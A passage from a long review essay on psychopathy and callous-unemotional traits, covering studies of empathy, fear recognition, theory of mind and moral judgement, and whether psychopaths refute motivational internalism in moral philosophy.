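| Hidden chocolate (out of 14) | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Triangles, reading intentions (out of 20) | 12.3 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Expected fear (1 to 4) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Expected guilt (1 to 4) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

These results don't establish that the callous boys' understanding of people is intact, though it may be. The chocolate story was too easy to show how well they understand people, since all of them got full marks. On the harder triangles task, their average was closer to the autistic boys' than to the ordinary boys'. They scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the ordinary boys, a difference that a study of this size can easily miss. The callous boys also had lower IQs (87 on average, against 100), which may explain the difference.

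The callous boys expected to feel nearly "quite a bit" of guilt, not significantly less than the others expected. Jones and colleagues suspect that some boys gave the answer they thought they ought to give. The paper concludes that the emotional deficit is specific to callous boys, but it reports no significant difference between them and the boys with conduct problems alone on any measure of feeling. The boys with conduct problems alone fell between the callous boys and the ordinary boys on both fear and guilt.

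Autism isn't always the reverse of callousness either. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* reports that studies consistently find that autistic people have difficulty understanding others' feelings, but have mixed results on whether they share those feelings less. A child can also be both autistic and callous. Jones and colleagues cite a study of autistic boys with behaviour problems in which those who also had psychopathic tendencies had both kinds of difficulty.

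### Whether callousness and autism share genes

If callousness and autistic social difficulties are different conditions, mostly different genes should influence them. O'Nions, Tick and colleagues tested this with data from the Twins Early Development Study in *Examining the Genetic and Environmental Associations between Autistic Social and Communication Deficits* (2015). Parents of 5,630 twin pairs had rated CU traits at age seven, and autistic difficulties with social interaction and with communication at age eight. CU traits correlated at only 0.22 and 0.21 with the two kinds of difficulty. About three quarters of the heritability of CU traits came from genetic influences not shared with either kind.

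However, the correlation between the two autistic scales was only 0.27. The researchers also estimated genetic correlations, which are 1 if the same genetic influences affect both traits and 0 if the traits share none. The genetic correlation was 0.31 between CU traits and interaction difficulties, and 0.32 between interaction and communication difficulties. By this measure, callousness is about as separate from autistic interaction difficulties as those are from autistic communication difficulties, even though clinicians treat the two kinds of autistic difficulty as parts of a single condition.

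The questionnaires were also short and rather unreliable. The CU scale's internal consistency was only 0.47, which would make its correlations with other measures look smaller than they are. The study is good evidence that callousness is not simply a form of autism, but it does not support as sharp a division between the two as O'Nions and colleagues suggest.

### Harder tests, and questions about feelings

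Understanding what people think is different from understanding what they feel. For example, a boy can work out where someone will look for her chocolate without knowing how she feels about losing it. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) conclude in their review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, that callous young people and psychopathic adults have no particular trouble working out other people's thoughts. The evidence on whether they can work out feelings is mixed, and the reviewers suspect this is because some tests are much more complicated than others.

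In one of the harder tests, adolescents watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party, and the more callous ones were worse at saying what the guests felt. Most of the experiments with normal results used cartoons of three frames or fewer. In another study, psychopathic adults could tell from a cartoon that a character loved something, but had difficulty keeping track of two characters' feelings at once.

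The dinner-party film is an imperfect test of understanding, because following a 15-minute film also takes concentration. Chang and colleagues also point out that the guests are white and middle-class, so people from other backgrounds may find them harder to read. *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* describes the mistakes that 92 healthy adults made on the same test. Meaner people were less likely to read too much into what the guests were thinking, perhaps because they were less interested. Few of these volunteers can have been psychopathic, however.

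The largest analysis, *Psychopathic Traits and Theory of Mind Task Performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023), pooled 42 studies with 7,463 people in total and found that those with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks. Many studies have found that psychopathic people do as well as anyone else, but this is compatible with a small deficit, which small studies usually fail to detect. If the true correlation were −0.15, a study of 50 people would miss it about four times in five. The pooled result also counts against the popular idea that psychopaths are unusually good at working out what others think and feel.

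### What parents and teachers report

Questionnaires suggest much bigger deficits than laboratory tests do. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Rebecca Waller and colleagues of 59 studies of about 16,000 young people, CU traits correlated at roughly −0.6 with empathy, −0.4 with guilt and −0.7 with prosocial behaviour, such as helping, sharing and comforting.

Some of this comes from overlap between the questions, as with adults' ratings of their own empathy. For example, O'Nions's team took half the items in their CU scale from a general questionnaire about children's strengths and difficulties, which researchers also use to measure prosocial behaviour.

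Results also depend on who answers the questions. Chang and colleagues report that young people with CU traits say they have little or no difficulty understanding others, while their parents and teachers say they have a good deal. The young people may lack insight, or they may know the right answer to a question about empathy but seldom act on it at home. Some may lie. In *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders*, Robinson and Rogers (2015) asked 81 male detainees to try to appear empathetic, and the paper describes empathy measures as vulnerable to such faking.

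### Recognising fear

Psychopathic people have particular difficulty recognising fear, perhaps because they have felt too little of it to know it well. Marsh describes a study in which adolescents recalled emotional events in their lives. Two of those with psychopathic traits said they had never felt afraid. None of the healthy adolescents said this.

Mark Dadds and colleagues found a simpler explanation that seems to fit many callous boys, who may miss fear because they look less at the eyes, where it largely shows. In 2006, they asked boys to name the emotions in photographs of faces. Boys with more CU traits were worse at recognising fear, but this difference disappeared when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. The same instruction had helped S.M., the woman without amygdalae. Two years later, Dadds's team tracked boys' gaze and found that callous boys spent less time looking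 at eyes.

These boys apparently knew what fear looks like but did not look for it. But a boy who looks at his mother's eyes because a researcher told him to may still not care how she feels. In Dadds's later trial, teaching parents to make more eye contact with their children reduced the children's callousness no more than teaching the parents child-led play.

Ciucci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Emotion Perception Accuracy and Bias in Youths*, looked at the mistakes that young people make. They showed 293 Italian pupils, aged about 13, photographs of 120 faces for half a second each. The faces were happy, sad, angry, frightened or neutral. A pupil who answered "frightened" every time would get all the frightened faces right, so the researchers used a score that corrects for this:

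accuracy = (correct answers)² / (faces showing the emotion × times the pupil chose it)

Suppose two pupils each recognise 20 of the 24 frightened faces. If the first chooses "frightened" 24 times in all, she scores 400 / (24 × 24), or 0.69. If the second chooses it 40 times, he scores 400 / (24 × 40), or 0.42.

Pupils with more CU traits were less accurate at recognizing emotions in faces, especially fear and anger, and they tended to mistake fear for anger. If the boy on the wall mistakes his sister's fear for anger at him, he has less reason to feel sorry for her and more reason to push. His problem would then be partly that he misunderstands what she feels.

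Results from other studies differ on how large the problem is. Ciucci and colleagues cite one study in which callous children were slower than other children to recognise fear, sadness and anger but made no more errors, and a few in which they recognised fear better. In one experiment, callous young people were worse at recognising emotions in general when they could look where they liked, but better at recognising fear when a cross on the screen drew their gaze to the eyes.

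Age may explain some of the disagreement. Jones and colleagues describe a study in which parents of callous boys under nine said their sons had trouble identifying other people's feelings and also did not care about them. The trouble identifying feelings was less apparent in older boys. Callous children may eventually learn to read feelings because it helps them get what they want. If so, "knows but does not care" describes a callous teenager better than a callous six-year-old.

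### Seeing the room from someone else's position

Most tests show what people can do when prompted but provide little evidence of what they do in everyday life, where nobody tells a boy to look at his sister's eyes or asks him what she is thinking. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested perspective-taking in high-security prisoners both with and without prompting.

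Each prisoner saw a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a figure, dressed as an inmate, standing in the middle. Some of the dots could be behind the figure. With three dots in front of the figure and two behind, for example, the prisoner saw five and the figure could see only three. On some trials the prisoner had to say how many dots the figure could see, and on others how many he himself could see, in which case the figure was irrelevant.

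When asked how many objects they can see in a picture, most people are slower to answer "five" if a figure in the picture can see only three, apparently because they can't help registering what he sees. What he could see had less effect on the more psychopathic prisoners, but they did about as well as the other prisoners when asked to say what he saw. Neuroscience News's *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* reports that the prisoners who were least affected were also more likely to have been in court for assault.

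The task may not measure perspective-taking. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project by Callie Jones, notes that people show a similar slowing when an arrow replaces the figure. The figure may simply draw attention to the wall he is facing. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) found that this kind of interference was just as strong in non-social conditions. Santos had also worked on the prison study.

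If the sceptics are right, the experiment is weaker evidence about empathy but fairly good evidence for Newman's theory, since the figure the prisoners overlooked was irrelevant to their task and had no emotional content. Ignoring it also made them faster at the task, but the same habit would be more harmful if they ignored a person in their way.

### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues asked a similar question about feelings by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes the three parts of the experiment. The participants first watched films of one hand touching another in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again and tried to feel what the people in them were feeling. Finally, a researcher touched the participants'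 hands in similar ways so that the team could find the brain regions that respond to being touched.

When the psychopathic offenders simply watched the films, they showed less activity in these regions than the comparison group. When they tried to empathise, the difference became much smaller. Meffert's team concluded that psychopathic people can respond to others but don't do so spontaneously.

This result is striking, but it does not establish that psychopaths can switch on empathy. The instructed films always came second, so the offenders had already seen them once. The researchers measured brain activity, not whether the offenders felt sorry for the person in the film or wanted to help him. Instructions may also matter in other groups. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people also respond relatively normally when instructions encourage them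 to empathise, and less normally without such encouragement.

Psychopathic people don't always respond in the ordinary way when told to imagine someone's pain. Highly psychopathic offenders who imagined other people in pain had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, according to *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, 2025). The researchers thought some of these men might have found the pain rewarding. This is possible, but the region is also active when people pursue goals, so the activity doesn't prove that any of them enjoyed it.

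Some psychopathic people may also reach the right answer in a different way. In one study that Chang and colleagues review, psychopathic adults judged characters' feelings correctly but had unusually strong responses in several brain regions involved in thinking about other people. *Neural Correlates of Empathy in Boys With Early Onset Conduct Disorder* similarly reports that the boys whose amygdalae responded weakly had stronger responses in the medial prefrontal cortex than other boys did. They may have been working out by reasoning what other boys saw at once. That would explain why psychopathic people find film scenes with several characters harder than cartoons, since the scenes give them more to work out and less time.

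### Unable or uninclined

These experiments suggest that the failure more often reflects a lack of inclination than a lack of ability. Callous boys recognised fear when researchers told them to look at the eyes, and psychopathic prisoners correctly counted the dots another man could see when asked to. Such instructions would not have helped if they had lacked the ability.

A psychopathic person may lack the inclination to notice others' feelings because he is absorbed in something else, as Newman thinks, or because he doesn't care about them. An experiment could separate these explanations by making it useful to notice other people's feelings, without mentioning feelings to the participants. For example, a player might win more money if he noticed when his opponent was nervous. If callous players soon learned to watch their opponents' faces, indifference would explain their usual behaviour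 better than a general problem with attention.

A child who takes no interest in faces spends less time studying them, and after ten years he may be noticeably worse at reading subtle expressions. The small deficits in the pooled studies could have arisen this way. If so, they result from not caring about people, and teaching him to read faces would not remove the cause.

### Is it wrong if the teacher allows it?

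Tests of moral understanding usually start from a distinction that the American psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found in young children. Most children think hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They also think talking in class is wrong, but not if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call rules such as the one against hitting moral, and rules such as the one against talking in class conventional.

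The distinction between moral and conventional rules is a good test of Blair's theory, which implies that someone who doesn't mind a victim's distress would think hitting is acceptable if a teacher allows it.

In 1995, Blair tested whether psychopathic men distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men in British secure hospitals heard short stories about children who broke one kind of rule or the other. For each story, they said whether the act was wrong and why, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. The table simplifies his predictions and results.

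| | Hitting, if the teacher allows it | Talking in class, if the teacher allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Still wrong | Acceptable |
| Blair's prediction for psychopathic men | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Typical answers from the psychopathic men | Still wrong | Still wrong |

The psychopathic men failed to make the distinction, as Blair had predicted, but they erred in the opposite direction. He suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. This is plausible, since men in a secure hospital have good reason to want to look reformed, and calling everything wrong is the safest way to do it. But it also means we can't tell from their answers whether they knew the difference.

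The reasons the men gave are more informative. The psychopathic men mentioned harm to the victim less often than the other men. Mentioning it would have helped them look reformed, so perhaps they did not think of the victim. Each group had only ten men, so larger studies need to confirm this.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that anyone who called every act morally wrong would do no better than someone guessing at random. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts, told them that ordinary people considered half of these wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half.

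Total PCL-R scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did, so parts of the condition may still matter. The study is nevertheless much larger than Blair's and addresses the most obvious weakness in his method. On present evidence, the common claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones is probably wrong.

Blair asked the men what they themselves thought was wrong, while Aharoni's team asked offenders what other people think is wrong. A visitor to a foreign country could learn to identify all its taboos without accepting any of them. Aharoni's offenders knew the moral opinions of the people around them, but it is harder to say whether they shared those opinions. Whether someone can hold a moral opinion without being moved by it is a philosophical question.

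The distinction is also less clear than the classroom examples suggest. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about harms outside the classroom, such as a ship's officer whipping a drunken sailor centuries ago. Many thought the whipping was more acceptable if the authorities of the time allowed it. If ordinary people sometimes let authority settle whether a harm is wrong, an offender who does the same has not necessarily misunderstood morality.

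### Sacrificing one person to save five

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find pushing the man much less acceptable, even though both actions kill one person and save five.

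Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave dilemmas like these to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups found harm that involved physical contact less acceptable than harm at a distance, and the psychopathic offenders' pattern of answers was the same as everyone else's. Their paper is titled *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. The results give some support to the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. The claim that they don't care may well be true, but the study measured only judgements, not how much anyone cared.

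Cima's study included 14 psychopathic men, so it could also have missed moderate differences. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared 12 low-anxiety and 12 high-anxiety psychopathic prisoners with 24 non-psychopathic prisoners. Both psychopathic groups were more willing to accept indirect harm. Only the low-anxiety men, who correspond to the primary variant, were more willing to accept direct physical harm when it would save more lives. Cima's team had not separated the variants, so they might have missed this difference.

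Even if psychopathic people do approve more often of killing one person to save five, the difference may have little to do with understanding. A man may approve of pushing someone off a bridge because he doesn't mind killing, while a philosopher may approve because she cares equally about all six people, and neither has misunderstood the rule against killing.

Asking people what they would do may reveal more than asking them what is acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses studies that ask both questions, and says they suggest that psychopathic people may recognise moral matters without acting accordingly. In one, published by Sébastien Tassy and colleagues in 2013, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but they did not judge the sacrifice to be more acceptable. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be wrong about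 what they would really do.

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that more psychopathic people made somewhat different moral judgements, but the correlations were only between about 0.1 and 0.2. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55% of the more psychopathic half of a sample would be in the half with more unusual moral judgements, compared with 45% of the less psychopathic half. A difference that small can't explain why some people hurt others without remorse and most people don't.

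### How intact the understanding is

Psychopathic people seem to know moral rules about as well as other people do. The best studies find little or no relationship between psychopathy and the ability to say which acts are wrong, and the exceptions mostly come from small samples or from dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Most psychopathic people can also work out what someone else thinks, though they are probably slightly worse at it on average.

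The case that callous people have intact understanding is weakest for feelings. Many of them misread or miss fear, at least when they are young or nobody directs their attention to it. The claim that callous children understand other people as well as anyone and differ only in not caring would therefore not hold for many of them. Most of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that they could understand well enough if they tried.

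Poor understanding also seems unlikely to cause callousness in children. Chang and colleagues describe a study in which children's theory of mind at four and a half did not predict their CU traits at ten. In another, toddlers who reacted to someone else's distress with anger or hostility had more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy at 23. There are very few such studies, so the order of events is uncertain, but so far an unusual reaction to distress looks like a better early sign than a failure to understand it.

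## Whether psychopaths refute motivational internalism

When Aharoni's offenders picked out the acts that ordinary people consider wrong, they may have agreed or merely known what other people think. Many philosophers think this difference affects behavior. According to their view, motivational internalism, someone who really believes an act is wrong will be at least slightly reluctant to do it. Motivational externalists think that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and not mind doing it at all. A psychopath who knows right from wrong but doesn't care seems to show that the externalists are right.

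### What internalists claim

Everyday life gives internalism some support. If a man says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak with no sign of reluctance, his friends will doubt that he meant it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues) begins with a similar example.

The philosopher Michael Smith added an argument about changes of mind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates it with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop. Smith thinks internalism best explains why people's motives follow their moral judgements so reliably. An externalist has to add a further desire to explain this, and Smith thinks it could only be a desire to do whatever is right. He calls this a fetish, since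 a good person helps her friend because she cares about him, not because helping him is right.

Externalists have a fairly convincing answer. A person can want to be moral and also care about her friend. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone may start helping people because she wants to be moral and later come to want to help them for its own sake. David Brink points out that if nearly everyone has some sympathy for others, moral judgements will nearly always motivate, even though nothing guarantees it. On his view, one would expect the link between judgement and motivation to fail in someone without sympathy.

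The dispute matters beyond the study of psychopathy because internalism is a premise in a well-known argument that moral judgements are not beliefs. Beliefs don't seem to motivate anyone by themselves. For example, knowing that an antibiotic will cure an infection doesn't motivate a person who doesn't want to be cured. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, they must be something other than beliefs, perhaps attitudes of approval and disapproval. Without internalism this argument fails, though its conclusion could still be true.

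Internalists now accept that other motives can outweigh moral ones, so someone can think stealing is wrong, feel some reluctance and steal anyway. Many have weakened the view further to allow for people who think stealing is wrong but feel no reluctance.

| Version | What it requires of someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | She has at least some motivation to do it | One person who makes the judgement and has none |
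| Conditional on rationality (Smith) | She has some motivation, unless she is practically irrational | One such person who is practically rational |
| Conditional on normality (James Dreier) | She has some motivation, unless she is psychologically abnormal | One such person who is psychologically normal |
| Deferred, individual | She has some motivation, or related judgements of her own have motivated her | One person whose moral judgements have never motivated her |
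| Deferred, communal | Judgements like hers generally motivate people in her community | A community that makes moral judgements and doesn't care about them |

The deferred versions are meant for cases like that of a woman who spends 20 years helping the sick and poor and then decides that she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help, but the thought no longer motivates her. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean what she says. A deferred internalist can accept that she still judges that she ought to help, because her earlier judgements did motivate her.

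### Brink's amoralist

In the 1980s, Brink defended externalism by appealing to the amoralist, who recognises that morality requires something of him and does not care. The amoralist knows which rules other people follow and accepts that the requirement is a genuine moral one, but asks why he should take any notice of it. Brink thought that philosophers should try to answer this question, which nobody could sincerely ask if internalism were true.

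Internalists reply that Brink has imagined someone who talks like an amoralist, and that nobody could really be one. This produces a deadlock, because each side relies on its own sense of what is conceivable. A real amoralist would break it, since whatever actually exists must be possible. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists therefore cite everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression. The argument from psychopathy goes like this:

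1. Some psychopathic people sincerely judge that it is wrong to hurt others.
2. That judgement gives them no motivation at all to avoid hurting others.
3. If unconditional internalism is true, there can be no such people.
4. Therefore unconditional internalism is false.

The argument is valid, and one person who fully understood morality and had no motivation at all to act on it would be enough to refute internalism. But nearly all the evidence consists of group averages. A group of offenders might do as well as other people on moral tests and respond less to distress, yet include nobody who meets both conditions completely.

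### Speaking in inverted commas

The philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Robert Hare who devised the PCL-R) pointed out that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, saying "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong". For example, a criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge, in a remorseful voice, that he knows what he did was wrong. He is reporting society's opinion without expressing his own. Smith thinks Brink's amoralist uses moral words this way, and many internalists say the same of psychopaths.

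This reading fits Aharoni's experiment, which tested what offenders knew about other people's opinions. It fits Blair's and Cima's experiments less well, because the offenders in those gave their own verdicts, sincerely or not.

Critics object that the inverted-commas reply could make internalism impossible to falsify. If the only sign that someone is using moral words in inverted commas is that he doesn't care, internalists can dismiss every amoralist offered as a counterexample. To avoid this, they need evidence of his moral beliefs that doesn't depend on whether those beliefs motivate him.

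A psychopath could in principle show that he makes moral judgements of his own. Someone who uses "wrong" only to report prevailing opinion cannot coherently say that prevailing opinion is mistaken. If a psychopathic prisoner insisted that eating animals was wrong, though everyone he knew thought it was fine, and gave reasons for this when he had nothing to gain, he would be expressing his own opinion. If he then ate meat without any reluctance, unconditional internalism would be very hard to defend. The experiments on offenders' moral judgement mostly concern harms that almost everybody condemns, so they can't distinguish an offender's own opinion from his knowledge of other people's.

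### Patients who learned morality before their injury

The inverted-commas reply is less plausible for people who once had an ordinary conscience. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, can leave intelligence intact while making people tactless, irresponsible and emotionally flat, a condition researchers have called "acquired sociopathy". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848.

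The American philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). They answer moral questions as other people do, but often fail to act on their answers. Their skin also doesn't respond normally to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as evidence that their judgements don't motivate them.

Michael Cholbi tried to defend internalism without assuming it. He accepted that the patients are unmotivated, and that they reason normally about morality, understand moral concepts and do not use moral words only to report what others consider right or wrong. But he denied that they have the moral beliefs they seem to express. He suggested that they may only be reasoning hypothetically. Someone can see that if slavery is wrong, then selling people is wrong, without believing that slavery is wrong.

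Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that hypothetical reasoning can't explain the patients' answers. A person with no view about slavery would have nothing to say when asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings, but the patients say yes, like everyone else.

Cholbi also argued that belief shows in conduct, so people probably lack a belief if they don't behave as believers characteristically do. Roskies thinks this argument has a problem on either reading of "characteristically". If it means always, Cholbi has assumed that moral beliefs always motivate, which is the point in dispute. If it means usually, the patients may be exceptions.

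His last argument was that the patients are bad at working out other people's beliefs and so may be wrong about their own. Roskies answers that someone can know what he believes without having grounds to attribute that belief to anyone else. Fermat, for example, presumably knew that he believed his last theorem before he had reason to think that anyone else did.

Roskies suggests that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts, and to connect moral thoughts with emotion and action, but not to keep concepts they have already learned. She compares the patients with people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories of facts but still remember their earlier lives. Her model also fits the two patients injured in infancy, who never learned to reason normally about morality.

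Roskies has the stronger argument about belief, but her case that the patients have no moral motivation is weaker. Their unusual skin responses show that something is wrong with their emotions, but people can be motivated without a normal skin response. People injured as adults are also not usually violent, perhaps out of habit or perhaps because their moral judgements still have some effect. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2008 that these patients are motivated. Roskies has acknowledged that researchers had not yet done the best-designed tests.

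### Whether psychopaths have the concept of wrongness

Unlike these patients, many psychopaths may never have had an ordinary conscience. Some internalists conclude that these psychopaths never learned what "wrong" means. Kennett and Fine relied partly on Blair's finding that psychopathic men failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Aharoni's larger study has since made that evidence look much weaker.

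Smith has a different argument, which doesn't depend on how well psychopaths do in tests. He imagines someone blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words as reliably as anyone. This person arguably doesn't fully grasp what "red" means, because he has never seen the colour. Similarly, a psychopath might sort acts into right and wrong perfectly and still lack the concepts. But the comparison works only if being motivated by moral judgements is as essential to understanding "wrong" as seeing is to understanding "red", which an externalist has no reason to grant.

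The American philosopher Jesse Prinz tries to give a reason. He thinks that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, so a person with no bad feelings about cruelty cannot make the ordinary judgement that it is wrong. He cites evidence that people have emotions when they judge moral questions, and that disgust, for example, makes them judge more harshly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, this doesn't show that the emotion is part of the judgement. Morality matters to most people, so one would expect them to have feelings about it even if those feelings were not part of the judgement.

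Prinz also appeals to what ordinary people say. In one study, participants read about a man who smokes marijuana, feels no guilt about it, doesn't hold it against other smokers and says that it is wrong. Most thought he didn't really believe it was wrong. In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols got a different result when he described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most people he asked thought the criminal really did understand that it was wrong.

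These results don't strictly conflict, since Nichols's question was about understanding and the marijuana study's was about belief. But they suggest that people have no settled view of the kind internalists describe. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* also reports little support among lay people for the best-known versions of internalism. Surveys can't show whether internalism is true, but they make it harder to present internalism as common sense.

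Some of the disagreement may come from ambiguity in the phrase "moral judgement". Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, criticises an argument that psychopaths are not criminally responsible, on the grounds that it is ambiguous about what counts as their moral judgement, their emotional deficit and their insensitivity to reasons. The argument from psychopathy against internalism can go wrong in the same way. Many psychopaths clearly make moral judgements if that means knowing which acts are morally forbidden, but few internalists would claim that such knowledge must motivate. Internalism does apply if a moral judgement is a personal conviction that an act is wrong, but the experiments hardly ever measure such convictions.

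The philosopher Neil Levy points out that someone might not grasp what is distinctively bad about causing distress but still know that the law forbids it. If moral understanding comes in degrees, some psychopaths may have too little of it to refute internalism, even though they are not ignorant.

### Motivation too weak to notice

An internalist can also accept that psychopaths make real moral judgements and claim that these judgements motivate them slightly. A psychopath who robs a shop may have felt a faint reluctance that his desire for money easily outweighed, so the robbery doesn't show that his moral judgement gave him no motivation at all.

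A motive this weak would be almost impossible to detect from behaviour. Suppose a man has many chances to steal, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 100, and fear of prison stops him whenever the gain is below 50, so he steals half the time. If believing that theft is wrong adds a reluctance worth 1, he steals only when the gain is above 51, which is 49% of the time. A researcher would need to watch him face almost 40,000 temptations with the belief, and as many without it, to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

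Bodily measures don't settle whether psychopaths refute internalism. Psychopathic offenders often respond less than other people to pictures of distress, but they usually still respond somewhat, and the offenders in Meffert's experiment responded more when they tried to empathise. A faint response wouldn't prove internalism right either, because an offender might dislike the sight of blood for reasons unrelated to his belief that stabbing people is wrong.

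A better test would be to change a person's moral opinion while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could find an act that a psychopathic person thinks is harmless, give him good evidence that it wrongs someone, and see whether he becomes less willing to do it in secret. If he accepted the evidence and changed his opinion but behaved exactly as before, that would count against internalism, though an internalist could still say that the effect was too small to measure. An externalist could fairly reply that it isn't worth defending the existence of a motive that has no detectable effect in any circumstances.

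In his 2014 chapter *Do Psychopaths Refute Internalism?*, the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubted that the available data could settle the question. The argument against internalism requires that psychopaths sincerely hold moral beliefs and wholly lack the corresponding motivation, and the data don't firmly establish either claim.

### Whether an unmoved person must be irrational

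Smith's internalism allows that people can judge an act right without being motivated to do it, as long as they are practically irrational. Roskies objects that this exception threatens to make the view trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith has claimed only that people who want to do what they judge best are motivated to do it.

Smith can answer that he has a fuller account of rationality. On his analysis, judging an act right means believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this and doesn't want to do it is inconsistent, a little like a person who admits that the evidence for a claim is overwhelming and still doesn't believe it. This isn't trivial, but it depends on Smith's analysis. A psychopath might say that hurting people is wrong and that he wouldn't care about it however rational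 he became. Smith would have to say that this man doesn't really think it is wrong, and Brink would see no reason to agree.

Smith is a moral rationalist: he holds that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a fully rational person would see the point of them. Sentimentalists think morality depends on feelings such as sympathy and guilt. In the paper containing his survey, Nichols argued that psychopaths threaten rationalism. Psychopaths seemed to reason about as well as other people yet go wrong about morality, and their weak emotional response to suffering seemed to be the best explanation.

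Nichols's argument also relied on Blair's finding about moral and conventional rules. If most psychopaths can identify moral wrongs, they don't have the defect of judgement that Nichols wanted to explain. But rationalists still face a simpler problem. If a perfectly rational person can know that something is wrong and not care, it is hard to see how reason requires him to care.

Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired and that rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. Some of the learning experiments support the claim of impairment, since psychopathic people kept making choices that lost them money. People who can't look after their own interests may well have trouble considering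 other people's interests too.

This explains recklessness better than indifference. Many impulsive people feel terrible about the harm they do. In Elster's study, slowness to learn from punishment was unrelated to CU traits among young people with conduct disorder, so it can't explain why only some of them lack remorse. Rationalists would need to find a fault of reasoning specific to callous people.

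Kennett has also used autism to argue that conscience doesn't depend on empathy. Many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but care a great deal about doing the right thing, and she thinks this concern comes from respect for reasons, which psychopaths lack. But autistic people mainly have difficulty working out what others feel. The autistic boys in the study by Jones, Happé and colleagues said they would care about a victim as much as ordinary boys did. So the comparison shows that a person can have a conscience without being good at working out what others feel, but not that he can have one without feeling anything for them.

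Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, argues that rationalists should stop looking for a defect of reason separate from the psychopath's emotional deficit. Drawing on Antonio Damasio's work, he argues that emotion is involved in responding to reasons. On this view, someone who feels nothing at the thought of a victim's pain is failing to respond to a reason, so his emotional deficit is also a defect of reason. This seems a better defence of rationalism than Maibom's, because it fits the evidence that callous people mainly lack certain feelings. But it concedes most of the sentimentalist's position, and the two sides may then disagree mainly about whether to call the failure irrational.

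*On Rational Amoralists* develops this last point, arguing that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If irrationality means being bad at getting what one wants, a psychopath who plans carefully and succeeds isn't irrational. He is irrational by definition if the term includes indifference to other people's pain, but then his existence is no evidence about whether morality is a matter of reason.

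Michael Smith claims that, as a matter of concept, moral requirements would have to be requirements of reason, and that such requirements really exist. In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine argues that a rational amoralist would mainly threaten the second claim. But if Smith gave up only that claim, he would have to conclude that nothing is really right or wrong. Zarpentine thinks it would be better to give up the claim about the concept, so that morality can survive without depending on reason alone.

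### How philosophers have used the science

Philosophers on both sides have been too quick to treat a few experiments as settled facts. In *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argue that several philosophers have systematically misread or simplified psychological studies to support the conclusion that psychopaths are not responsible for what they do. They suggest that the philosophers may have been following social scientists' example.

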